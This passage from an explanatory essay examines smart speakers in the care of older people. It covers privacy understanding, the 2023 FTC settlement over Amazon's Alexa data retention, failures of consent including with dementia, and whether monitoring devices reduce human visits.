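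The study is small, and the interviews took place during the Covid pandemic, so they concern the older, command-based Alexa. They cannot show how many older people misunderstand who sees their data, but they suggest that even careful explanation has limits. Participants found the session tiring, and one called it "worse than going to school", though she chose to carry on. If people need an hour of guided discussion to judge a few data flows, a longer settings menu will not protect them, but restrictive default settings probably would.

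Felber and colleagues found that older people tended to worry less about privacy than about cost and ease of use, and would trade some privacy for safety and the chance to stay at home. This may be sensible, but only if they know what they are giving up.

### The Alexa enforcement case

Even users who understand the settings have to trust the company to honour them. In 2023, Amazon agreed to pay $25 million to settle a case about Alexa that the US Justice Department brought on behalf of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency. The case is best known for its allegations about children's recordings, but it also concerned adults.

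Amazon told users they could delete their voice recordings at any time. The FTC alleged that when users did so, the company deleted the files in some places but kept transcripts elsewhere, in a form it could use to develop products. The agency said Amazon also gave 30,000 employees access to users' recordings for at least a year, although many had no business need for it. In early 2018, Amazon discovered a similar failure to delete location data, which, according to the FTC, it did not fully fix until early 2022.

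Amazon settled before trial, so no court ruled on whether the allegations were true. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Amazon Agrees to Injunctive Relief and $25 Million Civil Penalty*, the court order bars Amazon from misrepresenting how it keeps, deletes and gives access to voice and location data, and requires it to delete such data when users ask. The company also may not use the data to improve its products after a user asks for its deletion.

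If the allegations are accurate, this was a serious breach of trust that users could not have discovered themselves. A woman can learn from using her speaker whether its alarm rings, but even years of reliable service would not show her whether a transcript she deleted is still on a server. She depends on regulators, auditors and journalists to check whether the company has kept its promise.

The case is a good reason not to treat a delete button as a complete safeguard, though it doesn't show that Amazon still behaves this way or that anyone misused a particular older person's recordings. Someone who would be very upset if others heard a conversation would be safer having it away from the speaker or using the button to turn off the microphone.

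### How consent fails

According to *A Blockchain-Based Consent Platform for Active Assisted Living*, consent is valid only if the person is competent to decide, understands what she is agreeing to and agrees without coercion. An older person's consent to having a smart speaker at home can fail to meet any of these requirements.

When someone else provides the device, the most likely problem is pressure to accept it. A tenant may agree to a landlord's speaker for fear of seeming difficult, even if the landlord would not mind a refusal. A mother may accept one from her son because he has already paid for it and is there to install it. Langford (2026), in *What Texas can learn from Japan's tech investment for the elderly*, reports that some Japanese cities give older residents low-cost devices so that their families can monitor them better. A free device is welcome to someone on a small pension,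 but people find it hard to accept a gift and refuse its main purpose. Clara Berridge, a social work researcher, says that older people are often left out of decisions about how and why to use such technology (University of Washington, *Older adults want more say in companion robots, AI and data collection*, 2023).

Cuadra and colleagues concluded that their participants did not understand the device well enough to give proper consent, even after weeks of use and several conversations with a researcher. Most owners get less explanation than these participants did. *Proactive and Ongoing Analysis and Management of Ethical Concerns* points out that artificial intelligence makes consent harder, because a system that keeps learning about its users makes many decisions without offering them a choice. A software change can also make old consent out of date, for example when a speaker that someone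 agreed to use for setting timers begins to remember her conversations.

A person with memory loss can give valid consent to monitoring and later forget it. *Enhancing Enrollment and Adherence in Long-Term Wearable Research on Dementia* quotes a warning that people who forget why they agreed to monitoring may become anxious and agitated about being watched, and may disable or destroy the equipment. A relative may take this for a symptom of dementia, but it may also be the person's only remaining way to withdraw consent.

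One remedy is rolling consent, which means explaining the device again at intervals and checking each time whether the person still understands and agrees. The experts surveyed for *Domain Experts on Dementia-Care Technologies* wanted devices to remind people how they work and who controls them, and the paper gives Alexa's coloured light as an example of a signal that the device is listening. But the light doesn't show that a relative can read the log later. A card beside the speaker with the relative's name and what they can see would be more informative, provided that the person can still read and understand it.

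People can also state their wishes while they still understand the choice. *Advance Planning for Technology Use in Dementia Care* presents a tool for this and argues that monitoring devices are spreading faster than knowledge of how to involve older people in decisions about them. If someone can no longer decide, a representative has to. Professionals interviewed for *Ethical concerns with the use of intelligent assistive technology* said that the representative should understand the device and follow the person's likely wishes, giving priority to any earlier instructions. Instructions written in 2020 may not cover an assistant that holds conversations, so the representative will often have to guess what the person would have wanted.

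*Views and experiences on the use of voice assistants* notes that people with dementia say they would prefer to stay in their own homes, and infers that in general they may be open to such technology. Even if most are, a particular person may not be, so asking the person is better than relying on a general preference. *Views of Caregivers on the Ethics of Assistive Technology* raises the question of whether monitoring restricts a person less than moving out of the home would, since the law requires the least restrictive option for people who cannot decide for themselves. Monitoring is often less restrictive, but the comparison is fair only if the person would otherwise have to move and the family has considered gentler options, such as a daily phone call.

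How much the assistant shares can also change over time. Larubbio and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Chang and colleagues, who showed older people storyboards of an assistant passing information to carers. Participants wanted the assistant to protect the older person's control for as long as possible and to share more if that person's health declined. Deciding when to share more is difficult, because an anxious daughter may take any forgotten birthday as a sign of decline. A family could agree in advance on what would justify more sharing, such as a second fall or a doctor's assessment, and on what the daughter could then see.

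### Will devices replace visits?

Monitoring can also change how often people come to the door. In *Granny and the robots*, Sharkey and Sharkey (2012) warn that using robots to care for older people could reduce their human contact. The argument applies just as well to a speaker that checks on someone, and runs roughly as follows:

1. Much of the human contact that older people have comes with practical help. A cleaner chats while she works, and a son calls in to see that his mother is all right.
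2. A device can do some of this work or make some of these checks without anybody coming to the home.
3. Busy relatives and care services that are short of money will therefore make fewer visits.
4. A device cannot give what a visitor gives, such as affection, touch and a sense of mattering to someone.
5. Losing human contact is bad for people's health and happiness.

It follows that such devices could leave older people worse off, even if every device works perfectly.

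The fourth step overlaps with the argument that artificial companions deceive people, but it doesn't depend on deception, since a woman can know what her speaker is and still miss the cleaner. The fifth has good support, at least as an association, because isolated older people tend to have worse health. The third step is the weakest, because a daughter who can see that her mother is up may stop ringing in the mornings, but she may also ring as often as before and talk about something other than her mother's tablets.

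The usual reply is that many users would otherwise have nobody. Ahn So-hyun, the nearly blind woman in Seoul who spends most days without speaking to anyone, has few visits that a speaker could replace. South Korea is also short of carers, so for many people the alternative to a speaker may be no company at all.

This is a strong reply on behalf of people who have no visitors, but it doesn't apply to a man whose home help comes twice a week and might now come only once. It also assumes the shortage of carers is fixed, when it partly depends on what governments choose to pay for. A council that has bought 500 speakers may feel less need to hire another visitor. The people who lose out would be those who never get a visit, and they would be missed by a study that only compared existing users' visits before and after they got a speaker.

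Care programmes provide surprisingly little evidence on whether this technology reduces visits from other people. According to *A Qualitative Study on the Experience of Smart Care Technology Utilization* (Kang, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), evaluations of Korean pilot projects have concentrated on emergency rescues and the money saved by replacing care staff. If so, some officials have treated fewer staff as a benefit rather than a risk. Kang and colleagues held focus groups with 13 older people on low incomes who had used AI-based emotional support and home sensors for three months. Some felt grateful and connected, while others felt indifferent or disconnected. Participants stressed that they could now be less of a burden on their families, which could mean fewer visits or just less worry between visits. The researchers did not report how many visits anyone received.

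Felber and colleagues found the same gap in a larger set of 156 papers. Fifty-four of them discussed the balance between human and artificial care, but they mostly described fears and hopes rather than counting visits. Some warned that relatives might withdraw, while others expected carers to spend the time they saved on the people who most needed it.

In a few programmes, human contact probably rose, at least for a while. Staff in Pyeongchang went to people's homes to set up the speakers. Kang and colleagues' participants valued the social workers who explained the service and answered their concerns. Pradhan and colleagues describe earlier research in which residents of an assisted living community used Alexa's jokes and music to start conversations with one another, though someone living alone in an ordinary house has fewer neighbours to do this with. Pilot projects also tend to have extra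 staff and money, so it is unclear whether the added contact continues after the pilot ends.

This evidence doesn't show whether speakers reduce visits. Care services could find out fairly cheaply, because many already record their staff's visits. They could compare visits per person over a year in districts with and without speakers, include people on the waiting list, and ask users how often relatives visit. Until then, a council that buys speakers could write a minimum number of visits into each person's care plan and require that a person make them.
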